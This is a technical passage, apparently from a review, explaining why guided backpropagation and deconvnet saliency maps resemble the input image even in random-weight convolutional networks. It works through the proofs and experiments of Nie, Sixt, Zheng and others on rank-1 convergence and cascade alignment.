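Deleting negative signals leaves what the pictures for different neurons have in common, and this common part looks like the input image. Nie and colleagues explained the resemblance in 2018 by analysing networks with random weights. They proved that if such a network has enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class is selected. The network has learned nothing, so a picture of its learned features ought to be noise instead.

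### One layer of random filters

The proof concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. The convolutional layer applies $N$ filters to every patch of the image, and the fully connected layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the ReLU's outputs. Let $y$ be one patch, written as a list of its $p$ pixel values. The $i$-th filter $w_i$ is a list of $p$ weights, and its response to the patch is $w_i \cdot y$. The filter fires if this response is positive. The weight $V_i$ connects the filter's output at this patch to the chosen class score. Nie and colleagues draw all the weights independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

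The backward signal reaching filter $i$ is simply $V_i$. At this patch, the three methods therefore draw

$$\sum_i V_i \, w_i \, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0] \quad \text{(gradient)}$$

$$\sum_i \max(V_i, 0) \, w_i \quad \text{(deconvnet)}$$

$$\sum_i \max(V_i, 0) \, w_i \, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0] \quad \text{(guided backpropagation)}$$

Each picture is a weighted sum of random filters. To see why the last sum resembles the patch, split a filter into a part along the patch and a remainder at right angles to it:

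$$w_i = a_i \frac{y}{\|y\|} + r_i,$$

where $\|y\|$ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The response is then $a_i \|y\|$, so the filter fires exactly when $a_i$ is positive. The remainder $r_i$ has no effect on whether the filter fires, and $r_i$ and $-r_i$ are equally likely. Over many firing filters the remainders cancel, while the parts along the patch all have the same sign and add up.

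The number $a_i$ is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $c$. If we set its negative values to zero, its average is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4c$. Counting the filters that don't fire as zero, the average filter is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_i \, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, \frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

The backward ReLU makes the remaining upper weights positive, and their average is also $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Since they are independent of the filters, the two averages multiply, and the guided backpropagation sum comes to about

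$$\frac{N c^2}{2\pi} \, \frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

This expression depends only on the patch, not on the class or the values of the individual filters. Different classes have different upper weights, but their average is the same once the backward ReLU has removed the negative ones.

Leon Sixt, who later co-wrote *When Explanations Lie*, pointed out an error in the proof of this theorem, according to the published paper's acknowledgment. The paper's appendix still contains a minor error. It spreads the filters that don't fire over the plane at right angles to the patch, although the backward rule sets them to zero. This doesn't affect the result for guided backpropagation, because filters spread over that plane also average to zero.

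### An example with eight filters

In two dimensions, we can draw filters and patches as arrows. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, illustrate their version of the proof with eight such arrows. Suppose we have eight filters of length 1, one every 45°, and a patch that points at 20°. A filter fires if it lies within 90° of the patch, so the filters at 0°, 45°, 90° and 315° fire. Adding these four with equal weights gives an arrow at 22.5°, close to the direction of the patch.

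However, the upper weights are not equal. Suppose class A has the weights below and class B has the same weights with opposite signs.

| Filter | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Upper weight, class A | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

For class A, the gradient adds the filters at 0° and 90° and subtracts those at 45° and 315°. This gives (1, 1) − (1.41, 0) = (−0.41, 1), an arrow at 112.5°. Guided backpropagation leaves out the subtraction and keeps (1, 1), which points at 45°. Deconvnet adds every filter with a positive weight, including those at 180° and 225°, which did not fire.

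| Method | Direction for class A | Direction for class B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 112.5° | 292.5° |
| Deconvnet | 157.5° | 337.5° |
| Guided backpropagation | 45° | 0° |

The gradient and deconvnet arrows reverse when the class changes. The guided backpropagation arrow stays within 25° of the patch for both classes, because every filter that contributes to it lies on the patch's side. The angle between this arrow and the patch shrinks as filters are added. With 800 evenly spaced filters and upper weights randomly set to +1 or −1, it would typically be about 3°.

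### From patches to the whole image

The backward pass adds the results for all patches, each at its own place in the image. A pixel usually belongs to several overlapping patches, about twelve if the filters are 7 by 7 pixels and move two pixels at a time. Each patch contributes a positive multiple of the pixel's original value. If all patches have the same length $\|y\|$, the multiples are equal, and the sum is the original image times a constant, except near the border, where fewer patches overlap.

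The approximation "picture ≈ image" holds only if all patches have equal length, which Nie and colleagues assume as an ideal case in the last step of the proof. Patches in a real photograph differ in length. The sum for each patch contains $y/\|y\|$, which keeps the patch's direction but discards its length, so the patches (4, 2) and (0.4, 0.2) both come back as a multiple of (0.89, 0.45). A faint texture in a dark corner can therefore come back as strongly as a bright one in the middle of the photograph.

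ReLU masks cannot record a patch's magnitude, because multiplying the patch by ten multiplies all its responses by ten and changes none of their signs. The masks of a random layer are measurements of the kind used in one-bit compressed sensing, a signal processing method that tries to recover a signal from random measurements after reducing each one to a single bit. *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* (2012) explains that such measurements lose the signal's magnitude, so the goal is to approximate its direction.

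### Why the gradient and deconvnet give noise

The gradient also uses only the filters that fire, so it could reproduce the patch. But its upper weights average zero, with positive and negative values equally common. About as many filters therefore subtract the patch as add it, and their contributions largely cancel, leaving a random remainder. Nie and colleagues prove that the gradient map of a network with random weights approaches Gaussian noise as the number of filters grows.

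In their appendix, they report a weak trace of the image in the correlations of this noise. That trace comes from the misplaced filters described above. A filter $w$ and its opposite $-w$ are equally likely, exactly one of them fires, and both contribute equally to the correlations. The correlations are therefore half those of an unselected Gaussian filter. Different entries of such a filter are uncorrelated, so different entries of the noise are too. Someone who saw only the noise pattern for one patch couldn't tell what the patch was.

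Deconvnet also fails, but because it doesn't use the forward ReLU masks. Its backward ReLU makes the upper weights positive, but it adds up all the filters, whether or not they fired. These point in all directions, so they average to zero. In this network deconvnet would therefore produce the same noise for any photograph. Guided backpropagation needs both the forward mask, which selects the filters that fired on the patch, and the backward ReLU, which stops them from cancelling.

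### How max-pooling rescues deconvnet

Deconvnet does produce recognizable pictures in ordinary networks, and Nie and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling. When a pooling layer follows the ReLU and a filter fired anywhere in a window, the switch points to a position where it fired, because a positive output is larger than zero. The switches therefore block much of the signal that the missing ReLU masks would have blocked. In the example with eight filters, removing those that did not fire changes deconvnet's arrow for class A from 157.5° to 45°, the same as for guided backpropagation.

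Switches don't match masks perfectly, for two reasons. When a filter fires nowhere in a window, all the values are zero, but the switch still records a position. The switch also records only one position when the filter fires at several. Adding filters doesn't fix either problem, so deconvnet can't recover the input perfectly even in an infinitely wide network. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may explain the texture-like pattern over deconvnet's images.

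This gives a mechanism for Samek and colleagues' remark that deconvnet gets its image information from the switches. Two years earlier, in 2016, *Tunnel Effect in CNNs*, by de La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues, had provided direct evidence that the switches hold enough information to rebuild an image. They trained a decoder to rebuild photographs from the switches alone, using 40,000 ImageNet photographs reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. Their encoder had three blocks, each with two convolutional layers and a max-pooling layer. Between the encoder and decoder they put a layer that could output only constants, so the decoder received information about each photograph only through the switches.

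The decoder rebuilt the photographs well even when the encoder's weights were random. On pixel values between 0 and 1, the root mean square error was 0.146 for a random encoder with eight filters per layer and 0.072 for one with 48, 96 and 192 filters in its three blocks. Reconstructions from the small networks kept the edges, but their colours were dull. When De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues first trained six of the encoders to classify images, the reconstructions became slightly worse for five of them.

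The amount of information in the switches helps explain the result. In the two largest networks, the switches take up 14 bits for each colour value of a pixel, compared with 8 in the uncompressed photograph. But the decoder, like the inverse networks of Mahendran and Vedaldi, had learned how to read the switches, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their content deconvnet uses.

Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found the same effect in VGG-16 in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their trained decoder receives a pooling layer's activations and its switches. When they replaced the activations of the fourth pooling layer with random numbers, the decoder still produced a noisy but recognizable image. Its relative error was 0.436, compared with 0.357 when the decoder received activations reconstructed with random filters. They concluded that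 the switches carry considerable information that no mathematical model had yet captured.

### How many filters are enough

Nie and colleagues tested the theory on the photograph of a tabby cat, at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Their convolutional network had 256 random filters, each with 7 by 7 by 3 weights, that moved two pixels at a time. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat, while deconvnet and the gradient produced noise. As predicted, adding a max-pooling layer made the cat appear with deconvnet and left the results of the other two methods unchanged.

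They then replaced the convolutional layer with a fully connected one of 4,096 neurons, each connected to the whole image. All three methods, including guided backpropagation, now produced noise. The same mathematics applies, with the whole image as a single patch, but this patch has 150,528 entries instead of 147. A random filter with so many weights is almost at right angles to the image, so each filter adds very little of the image to the result.

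To keep the computation manageable, Nie and colleagues reduced the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels, then increased the number of hidden neurons step by step. The picture improved, as expected, but even with 70,000 neurons it was worse than the picture from a convolutional network with 64 filters. They concluded that local connections, meaning filters that read only a small patch, are the second cause of clear pictures after the backward ReLU. They estimated that the number of filters needed grows in proportion to the filter's size, and that on the order of a thousand filters of 3 by 3 by 3 weights would keep the error for a patch below 0.1.

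Ordinary first layers have far fewer filters than that and still give clear pictures. Overlapping patches account for much of the difference. Under the assumptions of the proof, a fully connected layer with $H$ neurons and an input of $d$ numbers produces an image part of length $Hc^2/2\pi$ and a random part of length about $c^2\sqrt{Hd}/2$. Their ratio is

$$\frac{\text{image}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{H}{d}}.$$

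The same formula holds roughly for a convolutional layer if $H$ counts every filter at every position. The patches that cover a pixel all contribute the same pixel value, which adds up, while their errors are nearly independent and partly cancel. For the networks in the experiments, the formula gives:

| Hidden layer | Input numbers | Hidden neurons | Image/noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 filters of 7×7×3 | 150,528 | about 3,040,000 | 1.4 |
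| 64 filters of 7×7×3 | 150,528 | about 760,000 | 0.7 |
| Fully connected, full-size photograph | 150,528 | 4,096 | 0.05 |
| Fully connected, reduced photograph | 12,288 | 70,000 | 0.8 |

Convolution thus supplies many hidden neurons with few weights, because it reuses each filter at thousands of positions. The estimate fits the failure of the network with 4,096 neurons. However, it implies that the network with 70,000 neurons should do as well as the 64 filters, and Nie and colleagues found it clearly worse by eye. The convolutional network's photograph is larger, with twelve times as many pixels over which a viewer can average out noise. The convolutional layer also strengthens faint patches, which a fully connected layer leaves faint. Both differences would make the convolutional image look better, but nobody has measured by how much.

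### Deeper networks

In a deep network, a signal from the layers above takes the place of the upper weights $V_i$. Nie and colleagues argue that in a random network this signal also behaves like independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, so the first layer rebuilds the image just as before. Each entry of the signal is a sum over many neurons in the next layer, multiplied by random weights. The same weights help determine which of those neurons are active, so the weights and the masks are not strictly independent. Nie and colleagues treat them as independent in the proof because a single weight has very little influence on whether a neuron is active.

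Extending the one-layer proof to deep networks is doubtful for guided backpropagation, because the proof assumes that the signal coming down from the layers above is independent of the activations. In the first layer, each firing filter leans only slightly toward the input patch, and the patch is recovered by adding up many of these small biases. The same summing in the layers above makes the signal larger at neurons that were more active. Zheng and colleagues object that the signal then depends on the activations, which violates the proof's assumption. They argue that this dependence improves the recovery, in a process they call cascade alignment. If they are right, the 2018 paper's conclusion for deep networks still holds, but for a different reason.

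The experiments support the conclusion. Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 random weights and found that both guided backpropagation and deconvnet reproduced the fine detail of the cat image, including the background that a trained VGG-16 leaves out, while the gradient map was noise. They saw the same with photographs of a dog, a panda, a forest and a mastiff. The results were similar for a random ResNet-50, a deeper network with connections that skip layers, except for a grid-like texture that they tentatively attributed to those connections.

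They judged these pictures by eye, but the differences are easy to see. Zheng and colleagues later measured the resemblance on the ImageNet validation set with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two images, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They started with the ordinary gradient in a VGG-16 with random weights and switched to the guided backpropagation rule one layer at a time, from the top down. The similarity to the input rose as they switched more layers.

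### Earlier theories of running a network backward

The idea that a layer's operation can be reversed using its own random weights predates the dispute over these images. Arora, Liang and Ma (2015), in *Why are deep nets reversible*, studied fully connected layers with random weights. They generated an artificial input by multiplying a hidden layer's values by the transposed weights, applying a ReLU, and setting some of the results to zero at random. They proved that feeding this input forward through the layer recovers the original hidden values with a small error.

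Their argument uses the same kind of cancellation. Leave out the ReLU and let $h_i$ be one hidden value. After the trip down and up again, it returns as

$$\hat{h}_i = \sum_j W_{ji}^2 \, h_i + \text{terms from the other hidden values}.$$

The squares $W_{ji}^2$ are all positive and add up, while the other terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The ReLU and a small negative offset then remove much of the remaining noise. If $k$ hidden neurons are active and the artificial input has about $t$ non-zero entries, the squared error is at most on the order of $k/t$ times the squared length of the hidden layer, up to logarithmic factors. The proof covers up to three layers, with stricter conditions for the third, and Arora and colleagues checked the result experimentally for up to six.

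Arora and colleagues recover a hidden layer, including the size of its values, from an input they generated from that layer. Guided backpropagation instead starts from a single class score and recovers an image that enters the backward pass only through the masks.

Gilbert and colleagues came closer to the later case. They considered one random convolutional layer with max-pooling and reconstructed the layer's input $x$ by applying the transposed filters to the pooled responses. They assumed that the input is a sum of a few filters and that the filters come in positive and negative pairs, so that the ReLU loses nothing. Random filters then nearly preserve the length of such sums. If $\delta_k$ and $\delta_{2k}$ measure how far they distort squared lengths, for sums with one or two sets of active filters, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ satisfies

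$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \frac{5\delta_{2k}}{1-\delta_k} \sqrt{\frac{1+\delta_{2k}}{1-\delta_{2k}}} \; \|x\|.$$

The error is at most 28% of the input's length when both distortions are 0.05, but when both are 0.15 the bound exceeds 100% and is too loose to be useful. In one-dimensional simulations with random filters, the actual errors were mostly between 10% and 20%.

This reconstruction uses the sizes of the responses as weights, so one would expect it to resemble the input. Nie and colleagues showed that positive weights unrelated to the image also produce a recognizable picture, as long as the masks select the right filters.

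Recent measurements confirm that random layers keep a great deal of their input. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) took patches from the input of each convolutional layer and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct them from the layer's output. They tested 13 trained models, using each layer's trained weights and then random weights in that layer. In 10 of the 13 models, the reconstruction was worse with trained weights than with random ones, averaged over layers. Most differences were small. In VGG-16, for instance, trained weights lowered the share of recovered variance by 0.029 on average.

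The best predictor of recovery was the number of independent directions in which the patches vary, relative to the number of filters. This agrees with the 2018 theorem, where the number of filters also matters. But Spiridonov and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation, and their decoder uses the sizes of the responses and adapts to each layer. Their results concern the information available in a layer, not whether a fixed backward rule can recover it.

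### Weights that are not Gaussian

The averaging argument barely depends on the weights being Gaussian. It requires the remainders $r_i$ to cancel, which they do whenever the filters are equally likely to point in any direction. Zheng and colleagues call such weights isotropic and prove the one-layer theorem for them. Using a different isotropic distribution changes the constant $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$ but not the direction of the average filter. Zheng and colleagues also extend the theorem to other methods that delete negative contributions, including a common variant of layer-wise relevance propagation.

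To test whether isotropy is the relevant condition, they filled VGG-16 with three kinds of random weights. The first was Gaussian. The second spread the filters evenly over a ring, which is isotropic but not Gaussian. For the third, they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. In two dimensions, this fills a square instead of a disc, so more filters point toward the corners. The ring weights gave about the same similarity to the input as the Gaussian weights. The uniform weights gave a significantly lower similarity with every method tested and distorted the colours more, although the input was still recognizable.

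In two dimensions, the square distorts the result, so that for a patch at 20° the average firing filter points at about 14°. This distortion should almost disappear in a real first layer such as VGG-16's, where each filter has 27 weights, because a weighted sum of 27 independent uniform numbers is close to Gaussian unless a few pixels dominate the patch. The one-layer theory therefore predicts only a slight loss from uniform weights and does not explain why they did so much worse.

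Nie and colleagues proved recovery for Gaussian weights and did not claim that other weights would do worse. Zheng and colleagues are therefore unfair to present the experiment as refuting that theory, which they interpret as predicting that Gaussian weights should outperform both alternatives. The ring result extends Nie and colleagues' theorem. Trained filters are much less isotropic than uniform random ones, and Nie and colleagues claim only partial recovery for trained filters.

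## What trained weights contribute, layer by layer

Guided backpropagation images from a trained VGG-16 leave out background that appears in those from a VGG-16 with random weights. Some of the learned weights must therefore affect the images, even though the choice of class does not. Nie and colleagues combined trained and random layers in one network to locate these weights, and found them mostly in the early and middle convolutional layers.

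### Combining trained and random layers

VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks, followed by three fully connected layers. Conv5-1 is the first layer of the fifth block, and fc1 is the first fully connected layer. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights from the bottom of the network up to a given layer and left all later layers random. As they extended the trained part from conv1-1 to conv5-1, more and more patches of the photograph disappeared from the visualization. Loading trained weights into the layers after conv5-1 made almost no further difference.

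Five layers lie above conv5-1, two convolutional and three dense. They hold about 128 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights, so over nine tenths of the trained weights have almost no visible effect on the picture.

In another experiment, they loaded all the trained weights except those of a single layer, which they left random. With conv1-1 random, the picture became blurry and showed much of the background. With conv3-1 random, it was clean but still showed much of the background, and with conv5-1 random, it was clean and showed no background. Randomizing the 1,728 weights in conv1-1 changed the picture more than randomizing the 128 million weights at the top.

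However, randomizing conv1-1 also disturbs the layers above it. They keep their trained weights but receive inputs unlike those in training, so different ReLUs fire and the masks change throughout the network, and we can't tell how much of the blur comes from conv1-1's own filters. The result for the late layers is more secure. The forward pass runs upward, so randomizing the last layers leaves the masks and switches below them unchanged. Nie and colleagues ran these tests only for guided backpropagation, on the cat and a few other photographs, and judged the pictures by eye.

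*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) contradicts the result for conv1-1. The study also randomized one part of a network at a time, using Inception v3 (a deeper ImageNet classifier) and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost unchanged whichever layer was randomized.

The two groups may have meant different things by "unchanged". A blurry image of a cat and its background still has the cat's outlines in the same places, and the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, such as SSIM, give considerable weight to local structure. The networks also differed. But a VGG-16 with trained weights gives a visibly different picture from one with random weights. Both groups agree that this difference doesn't come from the last layers, and *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) confirmed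 this on VGG-16 for both guided backpropagation and deconvnet, so it must come from earlier layers, at least in VGG-16.

### How trained filters remove parts of the photograph

Random filters point in all directions, so some fire on any patch. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters cover only a small part of the possible directions and leave "dead zones", patches on which no filter fires. The ReLU then blocks every route back to these patches, so they are missing from the visualization.

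Suppose that training leaves only the filters at 0°, 45° and 90° from the previous section's eight, which were spaced 45° apart. None of the three fires on a patch between 180° and 270°, so the layer loses a quarter of all directions. The other patches also change. All three filters fire on a patch at 20°, and their sum points at 45°, so the trained filters shift the patch toward the middle of their range.

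First-layer filters in trained networks are mostly edge detectors, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. An ideal edge filter's weights add up to zero, as in (1, −1), so it doesn't respond to a patch of even brightness. If all the filters in a layer have this property but otherwise point in all directions, the averaging argument for random filters still works, except that the patch's average brightness is lost. A patch with brightness (6, 6, 2, 2) is reconstructed as a multiple of (2, 2, −2, −2), and the flat patch (6, 6, 6, 6) is reconstructed as all zeros. Real first layers also contain some filters for plain colours, so they keep some of the average brightness.

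Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation in a trained VGG-16 with a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel the pixel to its left. The two looked very similar on all three test images, but the edge detector marked every horizontal change in brightness, while guided backpropagation left out some patches of background. If edge filters in the first layer explain the resemblance, then the main effect of the higher layers is to remove those patches.

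A network can also produce edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In this network, the derivative at a pixel $p$ away from the border is

$$\sum_{d} b(p+d)\, w(d),$$

where $d$ runs over the nine offsets in a 3 by 3 square, $w(d)$ is the filter's weight at that offset, and $b$ is 1 where the filter fired and 0 elsewhere. In a flat region, the filter's response is the brightness times the sum of its weights, so the filter either fires at every position or at none. The derivative is then the same at every pixel, and the region looks uniform. Near an edge, the filter fires at some positions and not at others, so the derivative changes and the edge becomes visible. Edges in a picture are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to detect edges.

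Zheng and colleagues separated the loss of colour from the loss of background by starting the backward pass at a middle layer of a trained VGG-16, using that layer's activations as the signal. Anything missing from the resulting picture must have been removed by the layers below. Branches behind a bird, which were missing from the usual picture, reappeared, but the colours did not. Colour therefore disappears in the bottom layers and the background disappears higher up, where they say it fails to activate neurons. This is consistent with the results from partly trained networks, where the background reappeared with a random conv3-1 but not with a random conv5-1.

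### Do all the neurons in fc1 send back the same picture?

Nie and colleagues explain the small effect of the dense layers by arguing that all the neurons in fc1 send back nearly the same picture. They call this picture $F_{\text{conv}}(x)$, because it depends on the photograph $x$ and the convolutional layers. If neuron $m$ receives a signal $h_m$ from above, which the backward ReLU has made non-negative, the complete picture is

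$$\sum_m h_m F_{\text{conv}}(x) = \Big(\sum_m h_m\Big) F_{\text{conv}}(x).$$

A different class or different weights in the upper dense layers would change the numbers $h_m$, but these numbers affect only the overall brightness, and rescaling removes that difference.

As evidence, Nie and colleagues show that histograms of the weights leading into two randomly picked fc1 neurons look almost the same. But a histogram shows how often each value occurs, not which input it belongs to. The weights (1, 2, −1, −2) and (−1, −2, 1, 2) are exact opposites but have identical histograms. Even two neurons with independent random weights would have matching histograms. If all fc1 neurons do send back the same picture, the similarity must arise as the signal passes back through the convolutional layers.

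### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues described how this can happen. Some backward rules multiply the signal at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Repeated multiplication by such matrices makes different signals more and more alike. For example, take the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and apply it repeatedly to the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have nothing in common.

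| Multiplications | First signal | Second signal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Each multiplication triples the two signals' shared component, along (1, 1), and leaves their difference, along (1, −1), unchanged. After three steps, the shared component is 27 times as large as the difference. Negative entries can prevent the signals from aligning in this way. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) rotates every signal by 45°, so perpendicular signals stay perpendicular after any number of multiplications.

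Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, under conditions that exclude, for instance, the identity matrix, which is non-negative but never mixes anything. A rank-1 matrix has the form $c\gamma^{\top}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. Applied to a signal $v$, it gives

$$c\,\gamma^{\top} v = (\gamma \cdot v)\, c.$$

The result is always a multiple of $c$, and the signal $v$ sets only its size.

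This explains three of the insensitivities. Choosing another neuron, choosing another class or changing the later weights changes the signal $v$ that enters the lower part of the backward pass, but if that part has rank 1, the picture stays the same. The early weights, however, help determine $c$ itself, both directly and through the masks and switches, so the theorem doesn't imply that the picture is independent of them.

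The theorem applies to the $z^+$ rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ its weight to neuron $j$ above, and $w_{ij}^+$ the same weight with negative values set to zero. The rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\, w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k\, w_{kj}^+}\, R_j.$$

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the fractions form a non-negative matrix. Deep Taylor decomposition uses the same rule between hidden layers.

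SplitLRP, a newer method in this family from *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), also multiplies signals by non-negative weight matrices, and it behaves as the theorem would suggest. Its maps before and after randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 had a rank correlation of about 1.00, while the gradient map scored between 0.19 and 0.42, depending on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* attributes the stability to the rapid growth of signals under non-negative weights. In the two-by-two example, this growth also makes the signals converge, because the part they share is the part that grows.

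The later weights can affect the backward signal even when the finished map is insensitive to them. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) represents the backward pass as a distribution over paths through the network and measures the distance between two such distributions. It analyzes the gradient and a group of relevance propagation rules that includes $z^+$, but it does not analyze guided backpropagation. Randomizing the later layers changed the distribution of paths even where the maps remained similar. If the lower layers are close to rank 1, the signal can take different routes through the upper layers and still reach the same pixels.

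### Convergence in guided backpropagation

The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which keeps the filters' negative weights and uses a backward ReLU to set negative entries of the signal to zero. Which entries are zeroed depends on the signal, so no fixed matrix describes the step.

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence using a metric called cosine similarity convergence. They run an image forward through the network, choose a layer, and send two random signals backward from it. At each layer below, they compute the cosine similarity of the two signals. A value near 1 means that the signals point in almost the same direction and differ mainly in size. A method that preserves information from the later layers should keep the similarity well below 1.

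"When Explanations Lie" (Sixt et al., 2020) examined eight modified backpropagation methods, including deconvnet, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation, and found that all except DeepLIFT produce images that do not depend on the parameters of later layers. DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value for a reference image, such as a black one, and propagates back how much each input contributed to the difference. It uses negative as well as positive weights, so contributions can cancel and the argument about non-negative matrices does not apply.

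A calculation for random networks shows why a backward ReLU could have this effect without non-negative weights. Two independent random signals have a cosine similarity of about 0. When a backward ReLU deletes the negative entries of both, the similarity rises to $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, because the remaining entries are all positive and their products can't cancel. The next layer's random weights produce new negative entries but roughly preserve the angle between the signals. Another ReLU then raises the similarity again. In wide layers, a similarity of $\rho$ before a ReLU becomes

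$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)}{\pi}$$

after it. The forward mask deletes the same entries from both signals and on average doesn't affect the result.

| Backward ReLUs passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

VGG-16 has fifteen ReLUs. The ordinary gradient has no backward ReLU, so in the same random network its signals would stay close to perpendicular all the way to the input. Trained weights are neither random nor independent of the masks, so the numbers for a trained network will differ. But the calculation makes the measured convergence unsurprising, and it is a better reason than the histograms to expect the fc1 neurons to produce similar images.

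### Alignment with the activations

Convergence means that different signals end up as the same vector $c$, but $c$ need not look like the photograph. Zheng and colleagues try to explain both the convergence and the resemblance to the photograph with cascade alignment, in which each layer's backward signal moves toward that layer's activations and so gives a better picture of the layer below.

The first part follows from a short calculation. Let $a$ be the activations of the lower layer and $w_i$ the weights of neuron $i$ above it. Without biases, the neuron's forward input is $y_i = w_i \cdot a$. The signal that arrives at the lower layer is the sum of $R_i w_i$ over the active neurons, so its overlap with the activations is

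$$a \cdot \sum_{i\ \text{active}} R_i\, w_i = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} R_i\, y_i.$$

Every $y_i$ in this sum is positive, so deleting a negative $R_i$ always increases the overlap. In the first section's four-neuron example, the two active neurons had inputs of 2 and 3 and signals of −1 and 2. The overlap is 2·(−1) + 3·2 = 4 with the gradient and 6 with guided backpropagation.

Zheng and colleagues call any rule with this property a negative filtering rule. They prove that the property holds for the main backward rules of guided backpropagation, relevance propagation with the $z^+$ rule, Deep Taylor decomposition and RectGrad, a stricter variant of guided backpropagation that keeps only signals above a threshold. The property concerns overlap, and greater overlap doesn't guarantee closer alignment, because alignment is a cosine similarity and so also depends on the signal's length.

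They fill part of this gap with a theorem about a layer whose weight vectors are all perpendicular and equally long. In such a layer, a signal proportional to the activations produces a better picture of the input than a signal with independent random entries. For instance, suppose two filters of length 1 point along the two axes and the patch is (3, 1). The activations are then 3 and 1. The signal (3, 1) reproduces the patch exactly, while the signal (1, 1), which weights both filters equally, produces (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the patch.

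If this happens at every layer, the alignment gained at one layer improves alignment at the next. Random weights in the upper layers don't prevent this, because the calculation of the overlap holds for any weights. Zheng and colleagues conclude that cascading randomization, which replaces a network's weights from the top down, hardly changes the picture because it leaves the alignment process intact.

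The theorem's conditions hold well in a random VGG-16, where Zheng and colleagues found that the weight vectors of different neurons are nearly perpendicular and similar in length. In the trained network, the vectors overlap more and vary more in length. The first layer has 64 filters with only 27 weights each, so its vectors can't all be perpendicular, with or without training. As the theory would predict, the trained network's pictures were less similar to the input than the random network's, although the similarity still rose as Zheng and colleagues applied the modified rule to more layers. They measured only how similar the finished picture was to the photograph, which tests the claim about alignment at each intermediate layer only indirectly.

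### Deleting weights instead of randomizing them

The two accounts are largely compatible. If two signals each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the same activations, their similarity to each other is at least 0.62, so strong alignment implies some convergence. But signals can converge without aligning with the activations, so only alignment explains why the common picture resembles the photograph. However, Sixt and colleagues account for DeepLIFT, which Zheng and colleagues do not analyse.

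To tell the accounts apart, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in VGG-16's top layers instead of randomizing them. In the dense layers they kept the connections to only 0.25% of the inputs, and in the convolutional layers they kept only the first row and column of each filter. The pictures lost much of their content, whereas randomizing the weights had little effect. They argue that under rank-1 convergence neither change should affect the pictures, because any signal from the top should lead to the same picture. Their own explanation is that deletion disrupts alignment and randomization does not.

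Their objection has some merit. If the lower layers really had rank 1, the picture would survive any change above them that didn't cut off the signal completely. But convergence in a real network is only approximate, and it requires the layers to mix the signals thoroughly. The first dense layer of VGG-16 has 25,088 inputs, and 0.25% of these is about 63. A signal that starts from 63 entries of the last feature maps reaches some parts of the photograph only weakly or not at all. Sixt and colleagues measured convergence with random signals that start from all the entries, so their measurements don't cover such a sparse signal. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that the top layers don't matter at all, but it doesn't refute convergence under ordinary conditions. It suggests that the picture depends on how many connections the top layers have, and very little on the values training has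 given those connections.

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues fits convergence at least as well as alignment. To test whether a few strong activations keep the picture stable, they sent back only the largest 10% of a layer's activations in a trained VGG-16, then only the smallest 10% of those above zero. The two selections gave clearly different pictures from the lower layers, but the difference shrank as they started from higher layers and vanished near the top. The selections have no neurons in common, and the smallest activations make up only a tiny part of the layer's total activity, so the two signals start out different and become alike only on the way down. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures had left open where the choice of neuron loses its influence. Based on this experiment, the influence apparently fades gradually with depth and doesn't disappear at any one layer.

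## The weight-randomization and label-randomization tests

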